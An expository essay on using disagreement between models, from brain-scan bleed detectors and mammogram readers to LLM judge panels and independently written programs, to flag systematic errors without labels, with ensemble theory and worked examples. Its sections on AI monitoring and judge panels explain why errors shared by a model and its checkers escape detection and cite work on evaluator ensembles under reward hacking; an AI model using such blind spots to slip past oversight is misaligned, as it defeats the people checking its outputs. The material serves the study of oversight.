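# Disagreement between models as a way to detect systematic errors early

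## What comparing models can catch, and what "earlier" means

Comparing models can reveal errors without anyone knowing the right answers. If two models give different answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. The check can therefore run on every case, including those whose true answer will come out years later or never. People check each other in the same way. The UK government's guidance *Breast screening* requires two readers for every mammogram in the national screening programme. But if both models give the same wrong answer, the comparison misses the error. It is an open question whether developers can make these shared errors less common by making models differ on purpose, and whether they would then find errors sooner than with models that weren't deliberately made different.

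Suppose a hospital uses a commercial program that marks each brain CT scan as showing a bleed or not. It also runs a second model on the same scans, and a radiologist looks more closely wherever the two differ. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tried a larger version of this at Stanford, using five models to check one commercial detector on 2,919 scans for which they already had the right answer.

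| | All five agreed with the detector | At least one differed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 1,479 | 848 |
| Detector wrong | 138 | 454 |

The detector was wrong on 592 scans, and disagreement exposed 454 of them, or 77%. Disagreement also flagged 848 scans on which the detector had been right, so about two flags in three were false alarms. (Bleeds were much more common in this test set than in Stanford's own clinics, so these proportions would be different in daily use.) The 138 errors that disagreement missed, in the lower left, are the more serious problem. Fang and colleagues found that most of these scans showed either a very faint bleed or something that looks like one. Their counts of positive and negative scans match their totals only if "positive" and "negative" describe the detector's output. On that reading, 117 of the 138 were bleeds that all six models missed.

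### Random, systematic and shared errors

How well comparing models works depends on whether their errors are systematic or random. The JCGM, the committee that maintains the international vocabulary of metrology, defines systematic error as the part that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when a measurement is repeated, and random error as the part that "varies in an unpredictable manner". If a bathroom scale's readings jitter around a value two kilos too high, averaging ten weighings removes most of the jitter, which is random error, but leaves the two kilos, which are systematic error. A model's error is systematic if it recurs on a whole class of inputs for the same reason, as when a detector keeps missing faint bleeds.

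*Diversity Creation Methods* (Brown, Wyatt and colleagues, 2004) makes the same point with neural networks that estimate the sine of 2, which is about 0.909. The average of many networks comes close to 0.909 if their estimates scatter evenly around it, but if something in the setup pushes all the estimates upward, the average settles on a number that is too high, no matter how many networks it includes.

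Language models make both kinds of error. A model asked several times for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may answer KRAS G12C, which is right, on one run and G12D on the next, when only the random seed has changed. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* calls such arbitrary errors "confabulations" and separates them from cases in which a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception. Asking the same model again can expose a confabulation, but it does little to expose an error the model makes consistently.

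*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors a model repeats across samples persist, or even become more frequent, as models get larger. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with a reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. These results are a good reason to consult a second model rather than ask the first one again.

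Comparing models can catch a systematic error that only one of them makes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give the example of a model that confidently but wrongly dated the United States' entry into the Second World War to 1942. A second model, from another company, assigned that answer a low probability, and this mismatch marked it as suspect.

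A shared error is one that two or more models make on the same input. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the term "false agreement" for two models accepting the same false claim. If both accept that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two, their recorded answers match, just as they would if both had accepted a true claim.

A single disagreement is also not enough to reveal a systematic error, because it may be a random slip by either model. To find the systematic error, someone has to go through the disputed cases and work out what they have in common. Fang and colleagues did a version of this on 281 scans that radiologists had annotated in detail. They found that among scans with a bleed, the volume of blood had the most influence on whether the five models agreed with the detector.

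### Flagging and correcting

Flagging a case means marking it as suspect, while correcting it means picking the right answer, for example by majority vote. Both use the same outputs, but a group of models that is good at one may not be good at the other.

If nine of ten models report no bleed and the tenth correctly reports one, a majority vote gives the wrong answer, but a rule that sends every split case to a radiologist could catch the bleed. Brown and colleagues describe a scale, due to Sharkey, with a level for groups in which the majority is sometimes wrong but at least one member is right on every input. At the next worse level, there are inputs on which every member is wrong. Disagreement can still reveal these errors if the question has more than two possible answers and the members don't all give the same wrong one. If they do, comparing their answers can't reveal the error.

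It can also go the other way. Brown and colleagues cite a vote among 21 models with independent errors, in which the majority is wrong only 2.6% of the time. That figure corresponds to members that are each wrong on 30% of inputs. Such a group is excellent at correcting, but all 21 members would agree on fewer than one input in a thousand, so a rule that flags any dissent would flag practically everything. (Brown and colleagues add that real models never have fully independent errors.)

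Many correct flags can be lost before they lead to a correction, as a study of breast screening shows. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) went back to the mammograms of 45,602 women in London and replaced the second human reader with an AI system from Google. When the two readings differed, a pair of human readers made the final decision, a step known as arbitration. At one of the two centers, arbitration also took place whenever either reader wanted to recall the woman. The researchers knew which women were later found to have cancer, either through symptoms before the next screening or at that screening three years later. The human reader or the AI system had picked out about a third of these women, but only about 8% were left after arbitration.

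The arbiters also correctly overruled the AI system in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had recalled a woman without cancer. Of 84 overruled cancers whose position was recorded, the AI system had marked the wrong place in 36, so those flags were partly luck. In the other 48 it had marked the right place, and the arbiters still overruled it. The number of cases going to arbitration rose from 3,449 to 5,283. So a study that counts only flags will overstate how much comparison helps patients, and one that counts only final decisions will miss errors that the comparison had flagged.

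### Four ways of making models differ

An ensemble is a set of models whose outputs someone compares or combines. Its members will differ a little even if nobody tries to make them. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief by members of the brain-scan team, describes the standard case, the "deep ensemble", in which several models have the same architecture but each starts training from a different random point. This is easy to do, but Brown and colleagues reported a general view that random starting points are the least effective source of useful difference. In one experiment they describe, networks with different starting points generalized in very similar ways. Those networks were small by today's standards, so the finding may not apply unchanged to larger ones.

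Enforced disagreement is disagreement that developers create deliberately, most directly through a training penalty. This adds a term to each network's training objective that typically penalizes errors that correlate with the other networks' errors, or rewards answers that differ from the group's average. A weight sets how much this term counts relative to accuracy. The developer has to choose the weight carefully, because a group can become more varied simply by having less accurate members.

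Another way is to pick models from different makers, or models built by different methods. Fang and colleagues gave their five models different architectures and trained them on a public collection of scans. The maker of the commercial detector has not disclosed its training data, so the researchers could not tell whether the detector had learned from the same collection. It is often hard to check whether products with different names also have different training histories. Some office software already uses this approach. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes a mode called Model Council, which runs one question through GPT and Claude and summarizes where the two reports diverge.

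A developer can also assign roles, so that one model answers and another looks for faults. The same Microsoft product does a mild form of this, where GPT drafts a report and Claude reviews it. Microsoft describes the review as a way to improve structure, completeness and sourcing, which is a milder task than arguing the opposite case.

The last is the disagreement threshold, the amount of difference above which a case goes to review. Like the others, it is a deliberate choice about how much disagreement people see, but it doesn't change the models. In the brain-scan study, when the detector reported a bleed, the alarm went off if no more than two of the five models agreed. When the detector reported no bleed, the alarm went off only if all five disagreed. Even this strict second rule was not worthwhile where bleeds were rare. With bleeds in 5% of scans, Fang and colleagues put unnecessary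 reviews at 1.4% and the relative gain in accuracy at 0.41%. A more sensitive threshold sends more of the existing differences to review, but it has no effect when the models' outputs are identical.

### Three meanings of "earlier"

Claims that disagreement finds errors "early" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

"Earlier" can mean before release, during testing. A developer can run several models on a large pool of unlabeled inputs and check by hand only the cases where they differ. The developer can then find faults before anyone relies on the system.

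"Earlier" can also mean fewer cases between a change in conditions and an alarm. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Hospitals encounter it when equipment changes. Warren and colleagues cite a case in which an X-ray vendor's software upgrade altered an AI system's performance. They also note that only 0.9% of the images used to train the Google system came from Siemens machines, which make up 16% of those in the national programme. Fang and colleagues propose tracking the level of agreement daily, weekly or monthly, so that an unusual change would warn of such a shift, but they did not test this.

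"Earlier" can also mean before the true answers arrive. In the breast-screening study, establishing the full truth about a mammogram took up to 39 months of follow-up. A disagreement between two readers exists as soon as both have read the mammogram, so it can flag a possible error long before follow-up ends. But because arbitration discarded most of the early flags, Warren and colleagues concluded that replacing the second reader with AI did not lead to earlier detection of cancer.

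Each body of evidence covers only some of these meanings of "earlier". Experiments with independently written programs mostly concern faults that testing could find before release. Work on networks trained to disagree on new data bears on how quickly a shift in the data can be detected. Most studies of language models use questions whose answers the researchers already know, so they can test whether disagreement goes with error but provide little evidence about time saved. Systems in operation come closest to the problem of acting before the correct answer is known, but they rarely allow a clean comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

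### The case for and the case against

A check that relies on a model's own confidence will miss the errors the model is confident about. Gorbett and Jana argue that only an outside view can help. A second model is an easy way to get one, because it needs no labels and can run on every query. People with limited time for checking can then focus on the answers on which the models disagree. If accidental differences between models already expose some errors, it seems reasonable to expect deliberate ones to expose more.

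The argument against this method is that models trained on the same material will tend to learn the same mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists shared biases from pretraining and shared misconceptions among the likely causes, and several groups have measured such errors. Gorbett and colleagues object that using one model to check another assumes the two fail differently, and that people almost never test this assumption. Agreement may then do harm, because a radiologist who sees six models agree has a reason to stop looking. It is also unclear whether forcing models to differ helps catch the errors that matter. A penalty for agreement may push models apart on inputs where they were right, a model from a second developer may have been trained on much the same data, and a critic told to object can object to correct answers too.

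## What theory says disagreement can reveal

Part of what disagreement can reveal can be worked out with arithmetic, which is simplest for models that answer with a number. Suppose two models estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, and both answer 13. Their average is off by 3, a squared error of 9, but comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error. The developer then retrains them to differ, and they answer 12 and 14, or 11 and 15.

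| Predictions | Average | Squared error of the average | Mean squared error of the two models | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 13 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 12 and 14 | 13 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 11 and 15 | 13 | 9 | 13 | 4 |

The spread, meaning the average squared distance of the predictions from their own average, rises from 0 to 4 while the average stays at 13. Forcing the models apart around this wrong average has added disagreement without reducing the error.

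### Spread and error

In each row, the squared error of the average prediction equals the models' mean squared error minus their spread. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) proved in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* that this holds for any set of predictions. They called the spread "ambiguity", so the result is called the ambiguity decomposition.

Brown and colleagues give a short proof. Write each model's error as its distance from the group's average plus the average's distance from the truth. For the model that answered 15, that is 2 + 3 = 5. Squaring the sum gives the two squares plus twice the product, or 4 + 9 + 12 = 25. For the model that answered 11, the distance from the average is −2, so the same step gives 4 + 9 − 12 = 1. Over the whole group the product terms cancel, because distances from an average always add up to zero. That leaves

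mean squared error of the models = spread + squared error of the average,

and moving the spread to the other side gives the decomposition.

Krogh and Vedelsby took this as a reason to want networks that disagree. If the models' own accuracy stays the same, more spread makes their average more accurate. But in the table, the models' own errors grew exactly as fast as the spread, so the average did not improve. Brown and colleagues trace this to the models' variance, which is part of both quantities, so a developer can't maximize the spread without also affecting the models' own errors.

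The same equation can also help detect errors, because computing the spread requires only unlabeled inputs. Since a squared error is never negative, the models' mean squared error must be at least as large as their spread. A large spread therefore means the models' errors are large on average, but a small spread doesn't guarantee that they are small, as the row with 13 and 13 shows.

A large spread also doesn't mean that the average is wrong. If the correct answer is 10, two models that answer 8 and 12 have the same spread as the pair that answered 11 and 15, but their average is right. If training pushed every pair of answers four apart, the spread would be the same for every input and couldn't show where the models were wrong. Spread is a useful warning only if it is larger where the models are wrong than where they are right, and the algebra doesn't guarantee that.

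Krogh and Vedelsby found that it often was in a toy problem, in which five networks learned a function that jumps between two levels. They then used the spread to pick training examples, each time adding whichever of 800 random inputs the networks disagreed on most. The group's error fell faster than when they added examples at random. They also made the networks differ more by withholding a different fifth of the 200 training examples from each one. The group was about as accurate as when every network saw all the examples, so the extra variety only made up for the lost data. They reported that in other set-ups, withholding examples could make the group either more or less accurate.

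### Training networks to differ

Negative correlation learning, the best-known training penalty of this kind, puts the decomposition to work during training. Each network minimizes its own squared error minus a weight, λ, times its squared distance from the group's average. Averaged over the group, the objective is the models' mean squared error minus λ times the spread. Substituting the decomposition turns this into

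squared error of the average + (1 − λ) × spread.

With λ at 0, each network trains alone. With λ at 1, the spread drops out and the networks train as if they were parts of one large model whose output is their average, so all three pairs in the table score 9. With λ above 1, the networks can improve their score just by moving their outputs apart. At 1.5, the three pairs score 9, 8.5 and 7, although their average is the same. So within the sensible range, from 0 to 1, the method only reduces the penalty for disagreement and doesn't reward disagreement for its own sake.

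During training, the known answers pull the average toward the truth. On new inputs there is no such pull, and a mistake built into the training procedure stays where it is. Brown and colleagues set out a second formula that makes this visible. For a group of k models, averaged over the many ways training might have gone, the expected squared error of the group's average is

bias² + variance/k + (1 − 1/k) × covariance.

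Bias, the systematic part of the models' error, is how far they miss in the same direction on average. Variance is how much a single model's answer changes from one training run to another, and covariance is how far the models' answers move together. Adding models shrinks the variance term and using less similar models shrinks the covariance term, but neither affects the bias.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends this decomposition beyond ensembles that average numerical predictions. Expected loss equals the members' average bias plus their average variance minus diversity. Diversity measures how much the members disagree and doesn't depend on the true label, so it can be measured without labels. For the same reason, two ensembles can have the same diversity and very different biases.

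### Yes-or-no answers

If models give only right or wrong answers, there is no distance from the average to measure, and Brown and colleagues found no equally clean decomposition for majority votes. It is easier to count shared errors directly. Take two models with error rates p₁ and p₂. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on a share p₁p₂ of the cases. The covariance of their errors is by definition the difference between the actual share and that product. The error correlation, r, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, each of which is √(p(1 − p)) for a yes-or-no event. Rearranging gives the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use for false agreement:

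false agreement = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The analysis covers false claims, where an error means accepting the claim, but its algebra holds for any set of yes-or-no questions. False agreement, the share of questions both models get wrong, can't exceed the better model's error rate, because every shared error is also one of the better model's errors. Coverage, the share of the better model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing, is 1 minus the ratio of false agreement to the better model's error rate.

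Gorbett and colleagues use error rates of 10% and 5% to show how wide the range is. Per 1,000 cases, the worse model makes 100 errors and the better one 50.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Better model's errors exposed | Cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 45 of 50 (90%) | 140 |
| 0.3 | about 25 | about 25 of 50 (51%) | about 101 |
| 0.69 (the most possible) | 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 |

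Both models are exactly as accurate in every row, yet false agreement goes from 0.5% to about 2.5% to 5%. In the last row, the comparison still flags 50 cases, but the better model is right on all of them. (The correlation can't reach 1 here because models with different error rates can't be wrong on exactly the same cases.)

The formula also shows that removing positive correlation between the models' errors brings most of the benefit, and that making the correlation negative adds little. Lowering the correlation from 0.3 to zero removes about 20 shared errors per 1,000 cases. With these error rates, the correlation can't go below about −0.08, where the models share no errors at all, and going from zero to that limit removes only 5 more.

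How much correlation matters also depends on how often the models are wrong. If two models are each wrong 40% of the time, both will be wrong on 16% of cases even if their errors are independent, and a correlation of 0.3 adds about 7 points. Making such models more accurate may reduce shared errors more than making them more different. When errors are rare, as in the table, correlation accounts for most of the shared errors.

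For three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them are wrong at once. That rate has to be measured separately, as researchers have done for language models.

### How many votes a group is worth

Adding models can do little about errors they share, because a group of correlated models carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is called the effective number of votes.

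Suppose k models make errors of equal variance, and the correlation between any two is r. The variance of their average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k². This comes to the variance of a single model times (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. With n independent models it would be the single variance divided by n. Setting the two equal gives

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

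At a correlation of 0.3, five models are worth 2.3 votes, ten are worth 2.7, and a hundred are worth 3.3. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no group is worth more than 3.33 votes.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, works out a more extreme case, in which twelve judges have biases correlated at 0.9. Together they remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Random noise that differs from judge to judge still averages out, falling to 0.29 of one judge's level. The panel's verdicts are therefore much steadier than a single judge's but nearly as biased, and anyone who took steadiness for accuracy would trust the panel too much.

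The formula describes averaging, so it is more relevant to correcting errors than to flagging them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the matching formula for disagreement among judges, which are models that score other models' responses. If the judges have no fixed differences in leniency, the expected spread of k judges with correlation r is the single-judge variance times (1 − r)(k − 1)/k. This spread and the variance of the average error add up to the single-judge variance, as in the ambiguity decomposition. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.3, 63% of that variance shows up as disagreement and 37% stays hidden in the average. At a correlation of 0.9, only 9% shows up as disagreement.

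If someone knew how correlated the models' errors were, they could use the error that disagreement reveals to infer the error it misses. But calculating that correlation requires knowing the errors.

### The error that scores can't reveal

Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can overcome this using the scores alone. Suppose three judges give a long response 8, 9 and 10, and a short one 4, 5 and 6. Perhaps the long response deserves a 9 and the short one a 5, and each judge is off by at most a point. Or perhaps both responses deserve a 7, and all three judges tend to add two points for length and take off two for brevity. The scores, and therefore the differences between the judges, are the same in both cases.

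The general proof follows the same steps. Each score is the response's true quality plus that judge's error. If we add any amount to a response's true quality and subtract the same amount from every judge's error on that response, the scores don't change. The amount can differ from one response to the next. Because the scores are the same, so are the differences and correlations between judges, and anything else computed from the scores. Two situations with different shared errors can therefore produce identical scores, and no method that uses only the scores can tell them apart.

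Extra judges don't help, because the substitution works for all of them at once, and extra responses don't help either. The amounts can also average zero over all responses, as they do in the example, so the panel may not look generous or harsh overall. Training the judges to disagree more doesn't solve the problem, because the added spread in their scores carries no information about any habit they still share. Such training can help only if it makes some judges lose the habit.

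Getting past the limit requires information from outside the scores. This can be a logical constraint. Gorbett and colleagues, for example, use the fact that a claim and its opposite can't both be true to set a minimum on shared error. More often it is an anchor, meaning a separate measure of quality, which can be exact for a math problem with a known answer. Checking a few responses this way would show whether the long ones were better.

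Most anchors are imperfect. If an anchor rates a response one point too low, every judge seems one point too generous on it. Afrin and Shihab show that an anchor's random mistakes look exactly like an error shared by all the judges, and leave the disagreement between judges unchanged. So a single noisy anchor makes the shared error look larger than it is.

Afrin and Shihab use a second anchor to correct for the first one's mistakes. The analyst estimates the judges' errors twice, once against each anchor, and measures how the two sets of estimates vary together. An anchor's own mistakes appear in only one set, so they average out, while the judges' shared error appears in both. In simulations with a true value of 0.625, the method's result was within 0.002 of that value at every noise level. The method requires the anchors' mistakes to be unrelated to each other and to the judges', so Afrin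 and Shihab recommend anchors of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. Two learned anchors that they compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math problems. On open-ended prompts, where a reliable anchor would be most valuable, the correlation was −0.21, meaning the two tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

An anchor may share the judges' biases, for instance if the people who built it also liked long answers. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows that two judges and two anchors are enough to estimate how contaminated each anchor is, but only if a single shared factor explains all the common error. Both real panels in the study, one of human raters and one of language models from six providers, failed a preliminary test of that assumption. As with judges alone, an error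 that all the judges and anchors share equally goes undetected, because the estimator counts it as quality.

### Why separate work still fails together

The algebra so far treats error correlation as a given. Engineers who study software reliability have a theory of where the correlation comes from. The theory grew out of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voting mechanism compares the outputs. Supporters of this method hoped that if the teams didn't communicate, their programs would fail independently.

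Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this doesn't follow. They imagined all the programs that programmers might write for a task and gave each input a difficulty, the share of those programs that fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on an input with a probability equal to its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

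(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The square is the rate at which both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So if some inputs are harder than others, even programs written in complete isolation will tend to fail together. When one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to have failed too.

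Suppose two kinds of input are equally common, and each version fails on 2% of the first kind and never on the second. Each version then fails on 1% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would both fail on 1 input in 10,000. If failures are independent only within each kind, both versions fail on 0.02 × 0.02 of the first kind, or 4 in 10,000, and never on the second. They therefore both fail on 2 in 10,000 of all inputs, twice the rate expected if failures were independent across all inputs.

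Doubling hardly matters here, since each version still exposes 98% of the other's failures. Coverage falls much further if failures are concentrated. If versions fail half the time on a hard 2% of inputs and never elsewhere, each still fails on 1% of inputs overall, but both fail on 0.5%. That is fifty times the predicted rate, and it reduces coverage to half. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which coverage is only about 36%. Systematic errors are concentrated in this way by definition, because they recur on a whole class of inputs.

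Difficulty can vary because of how a program's logic is structured, regardless of how people think. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes reactor-protection programs that produced an alarm if any of several conditions held. An error in one condition had no visible effect while another condition was true, because the alarm was already on. Since the programs read the same inputs, their hidden errors tended to become visible at the same time. If the other conditions are all false on one input in ten, two unrelated internal errors will coincide in the output ten times as often as they would if the output failures were independent.

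Eckhardt and Lee were mostly interested in majority votes. On inputs that 60% of versions get wrong, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single version is, and adding voters makes an error more likely. With five versions, the majority is wrong on 68% of such inputs. But all five are wrong on only 8% and all five are right on 1%, so a rule that flags any disagreement would still flag the other 91%.

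The model applies to neural networks if training runs replace programming teams. Retraining the same architecture on the same data from a new random starting point amounts to drawing another version from the same population. If nearly every run misses the faintest bleeds on a brain scan, further runs will miss them too.

### Methods with different weak spots

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that developers build by deliberately different methods. This is the best theoretical case for enforced disagreement. An input can be hard for one method and easy for another, so each method has its own set of difficulties. The chance that both versions fail is now

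(average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If versions built by method A fail on 2% of the first kind of input described above and none of the second, and versions built by method B do the reverse, each version still fails on 1% of inputs overall, but a version from A and a version from B never fail together. Two independent versions would both fail on 1 input in 10,000, and two versions built by method A would both fail on 2 in 10,000. In the concentrated case, if the two methods had no hard inputs in common, coverage would rise from 50% to 100%.

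Bishop reports a real example of failures that could never coincide. In one of the reactor-protection programs, a certain fault always produced a 1 when it should have produced a 0. A fault in the matching function of another program always did the opposite, so only one of the two could be wrong at a time. Similarly, a detector that errs only by missing bleeds can never be wrong at the same time as one that errs only by raising false alarms.

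Such perfect opposites are rare, and Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They expected the difficulties of real methods to be positively correlated. Using different methods can still help in that case. The product of two numbers is never larger than the average of their squares. Applied to the two difficulties on each input, this means that a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If the all-A and all-B pairs fail together equally often, mixing the methods can't make joint failures more frequent, and it makes them less frequent unless each input is exactly as hard for A as for B.

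This advantage extends to larger groups as long as one correct version is enough, as it is for a developer who flags any dissent. If the developer builds five versions using three equally good methods, Littlewood and Miller's result favors a split of two, two and one over three, one and one. No such rule holds for majority votes among three versions, and Littlewood and colleagues note that three versions built by different methods can do worse than three built by the same method. So the theoretical case for making models differ is stronger for flagging errors than for correcting them.

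### The cost of a more different model

All of this assumes that the methods are equally good. A developer who already uses the best available method has to choose a different one from among worse methods, and Littlewood and colleagues describe how this can make joint failures more common. Suppose method A fails on 2% of the first kind of input and none of the second, as before, while method B fails on 3% of the first kind and 10% of the second. B differs from A, making most of its errors where A makes none, but it is also slightly worse than A on the first kind. A mixed pair therefore fails together on 3 inputs in 10,000, against 2 for a pair built entirely by A.

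A less accurate second model can also catch more errors, but it raises more false alarms. Gorbett and colleagues warn that a more diverse overseer may have a higher error rate. The comparison below applies the false-agreement formula to a model that is wrong on 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, paired in turn with three possible partners, one of which answers by coin flip.

| Partner | Partner's error rate | Error correlation | Errors exposed | Cases flagged |
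|---|---|---|---|---|
| A similar model | 10% | 0.3 | about 25 of 50 | about 101 |
| A different but worse model | 20% | 0 | 40 of 50 | 230 |
| A coin toss | 50% | 0 | 25 of 50 | 500 |

Replacing the similar model with the different one exposes 15 more errors and adds about 129 cases to review. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed error is and how valuable a reviewer's time is. The coin is completely independent of the main model and has practically the same coverage as the similar model. But only one in twenty of the cases it flags contains an error by the main model, compared with about one in four for the similar model. Low correlation and high coverage are therefore not enough to show that a second model is useful.

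A developer would also need to know these numbers before choosing a partner. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, concluded that there was no practical way to judge the correlation between two versions' failures without extensively testing the whole system. Developers usually know which languages, tools or training data they have varied, but they can't tell from this which inputs each version will fail on.

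## Experiments with independently written programs

The only sure way to learn which inputs each version of a program fails on is to write several versions and run them. Software engineers did this to test N-version programming, where N is the number of separately written versions. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) describes two ways to use the versions. With two versions, the system can detect an error when their outputs differ and switch to a backup system. With three or more, it can correct the error by using the majority's answer and continue running.

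Some engineers also wanted to use a second version to reduce the work of testing. They would run both versions on many inputs and treat the output as correct whenever the two agreed, so nobody had to work out the right answers by hand. Both uses depend on the versions rarely making the same error. Researchers in two early experiments assumed this and never checked the outputs on which their versions agreed.

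### Twenty-seven programs for one task

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in an experiment described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote 18, all in Pascal and from the same specification. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the answers. Including the intermediate steps, each program had to produce 241 yes-or-no results for every input.

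The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. They received 15 worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson drew a new set of 200 for every program, because a common set could have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and checked the results against those of a 28th program, which had been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or got any of the 241 results wrong. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, and a million such events would take about twenty years if one happened every ten minutes.

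Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed, and the worst, version 22, failed on just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* calculates from the programs' individual failure rates that independent failures would have coincided on only about 127. Knight and Leveson reported a z-score of 100.51, meaning the count was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough for them to reject independence.

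In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so none was limited to students who shared teachers and courses.

### What smaller groups would have caught

No input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail. Comparing all 27 would therefore have flagged every failure, and a majority vote would have corrected every one. Few projects could afford 27 versions, but Knight and Leveson's counts are detailed enough to calculate how smaller groups of programs would have performed. The table gives averages per million inputs over all possible pairs and trios.

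| Group | Outcome | Observed | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program | Wrong | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs | Both wrong | 13 | 0.4 |
| Three programs | Majority wrong | 37 | 1.1 |
| Three programs | All wrong | 1.1 | 0.0002 |

Pairs failed together about 36 times as often as independence predicts. Even so, when one program failed, a second program picked at random was right about 98% of the time. (Version 22 makes this figure look better than it otherwise would. It was responsible for half of all the failures, most of them on inputs that every other program got right.)

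The trios were much better at detecting errors than at correcting them. A majority vote would have given the wrong answer on 37 inputs per million, but on all except about one of these, the third program was right and the disagreement would have flagged the error.

Individual pairs differed widely from these averages. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those and 613 others, while version 12, also from Irvine, shared only one failure with version 8. Checking version 8 against version 12 would therefore have exposed at least 322 of its 323 failures. Checking it against version 20 might have exposed none, and would still have raised 613 alarms, all on inputs that version 8 got right. Versions 12 and 20 came from the same university and were written in the same language to the same specification, so a developer couldn't have told from any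 of these which would be the better check.

Comparison with version 20 might have exposed some of the failures, because the two programs could have been wrong about different items among the 241. Knight and Leveson's tables record only whether each program failed, so the table above gives upper limits on what comparison would miss. But if a system compared only the final launch decision, two wrong decisions would always match.

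### Shared mistakes and shared failures

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, and about half of these involved two or more programs. They explain two of the shared faults in detail.

Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, and cosines barely change when angles are close to zero. An angle of 0.002 radians is twice as large as one of 0.001, but their cosines differ by less than two millionths, so a program can easily treat them as equal. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times.

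The other fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to check is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is zero if the other two lie in the same direction and 180 degrees if they lie in opposite directions. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first program failed every time the second did.

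Programs can contain the same mistake even though they rarely fail together. But Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that apparently different mistakes produced correlated failures, because some special inputs cause trouble in several parts of the solution. The number of mistakes that programs share is therefore a poor measure of how often they fail together.

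When a developer is testing programs before release, partial overlap between faults is much less of a problem than it first appears. In an appendix to Knight's report, Susan Brilliant and Knight say the experiment initially led them to think that testing by comparison would be dangerous. After looking at the individual faults, they changed their minds about how common the worst case was, in which two faults cause failures on exactly the same inputs. Such pairs were very rare. Much more often, two faults caused failures together on some inputs and separately on others.

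Suppose a developer tests version 8 against version 20. The developer finds version 20's faults by examining the 613 inputs on which only version 20 fails. Once version 20 is fully repaired, it also gives the right answer on the 323 inputs where both versions failed. It now disagrees with version 8 on those inputs, so a second comparison exposes the shared failures. In live use, the shared failures may do damage before anyone has repaired either program.

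Bishop reports results that fit this account. Researchers retested three reactor-protection programs by comparing them and found 31 of 33 faults. They investigated every discrepancy and reran the tests after each repair. The comparison also exposed a fault in the programs that researchers on an earlier project had considered perfect. They had missed it because the acceptance test was wrong. In two other experiments, one of them on the launch programs, comparison found only 18 of 27 faults and 123 of 270, though it did as well as the alternative methods. Those researchers counted a fault as found only if the majority outvoted the faulty program. When two programs were wrong and the third was right, they didn't count the fault as found, even though the disagreement was visible.

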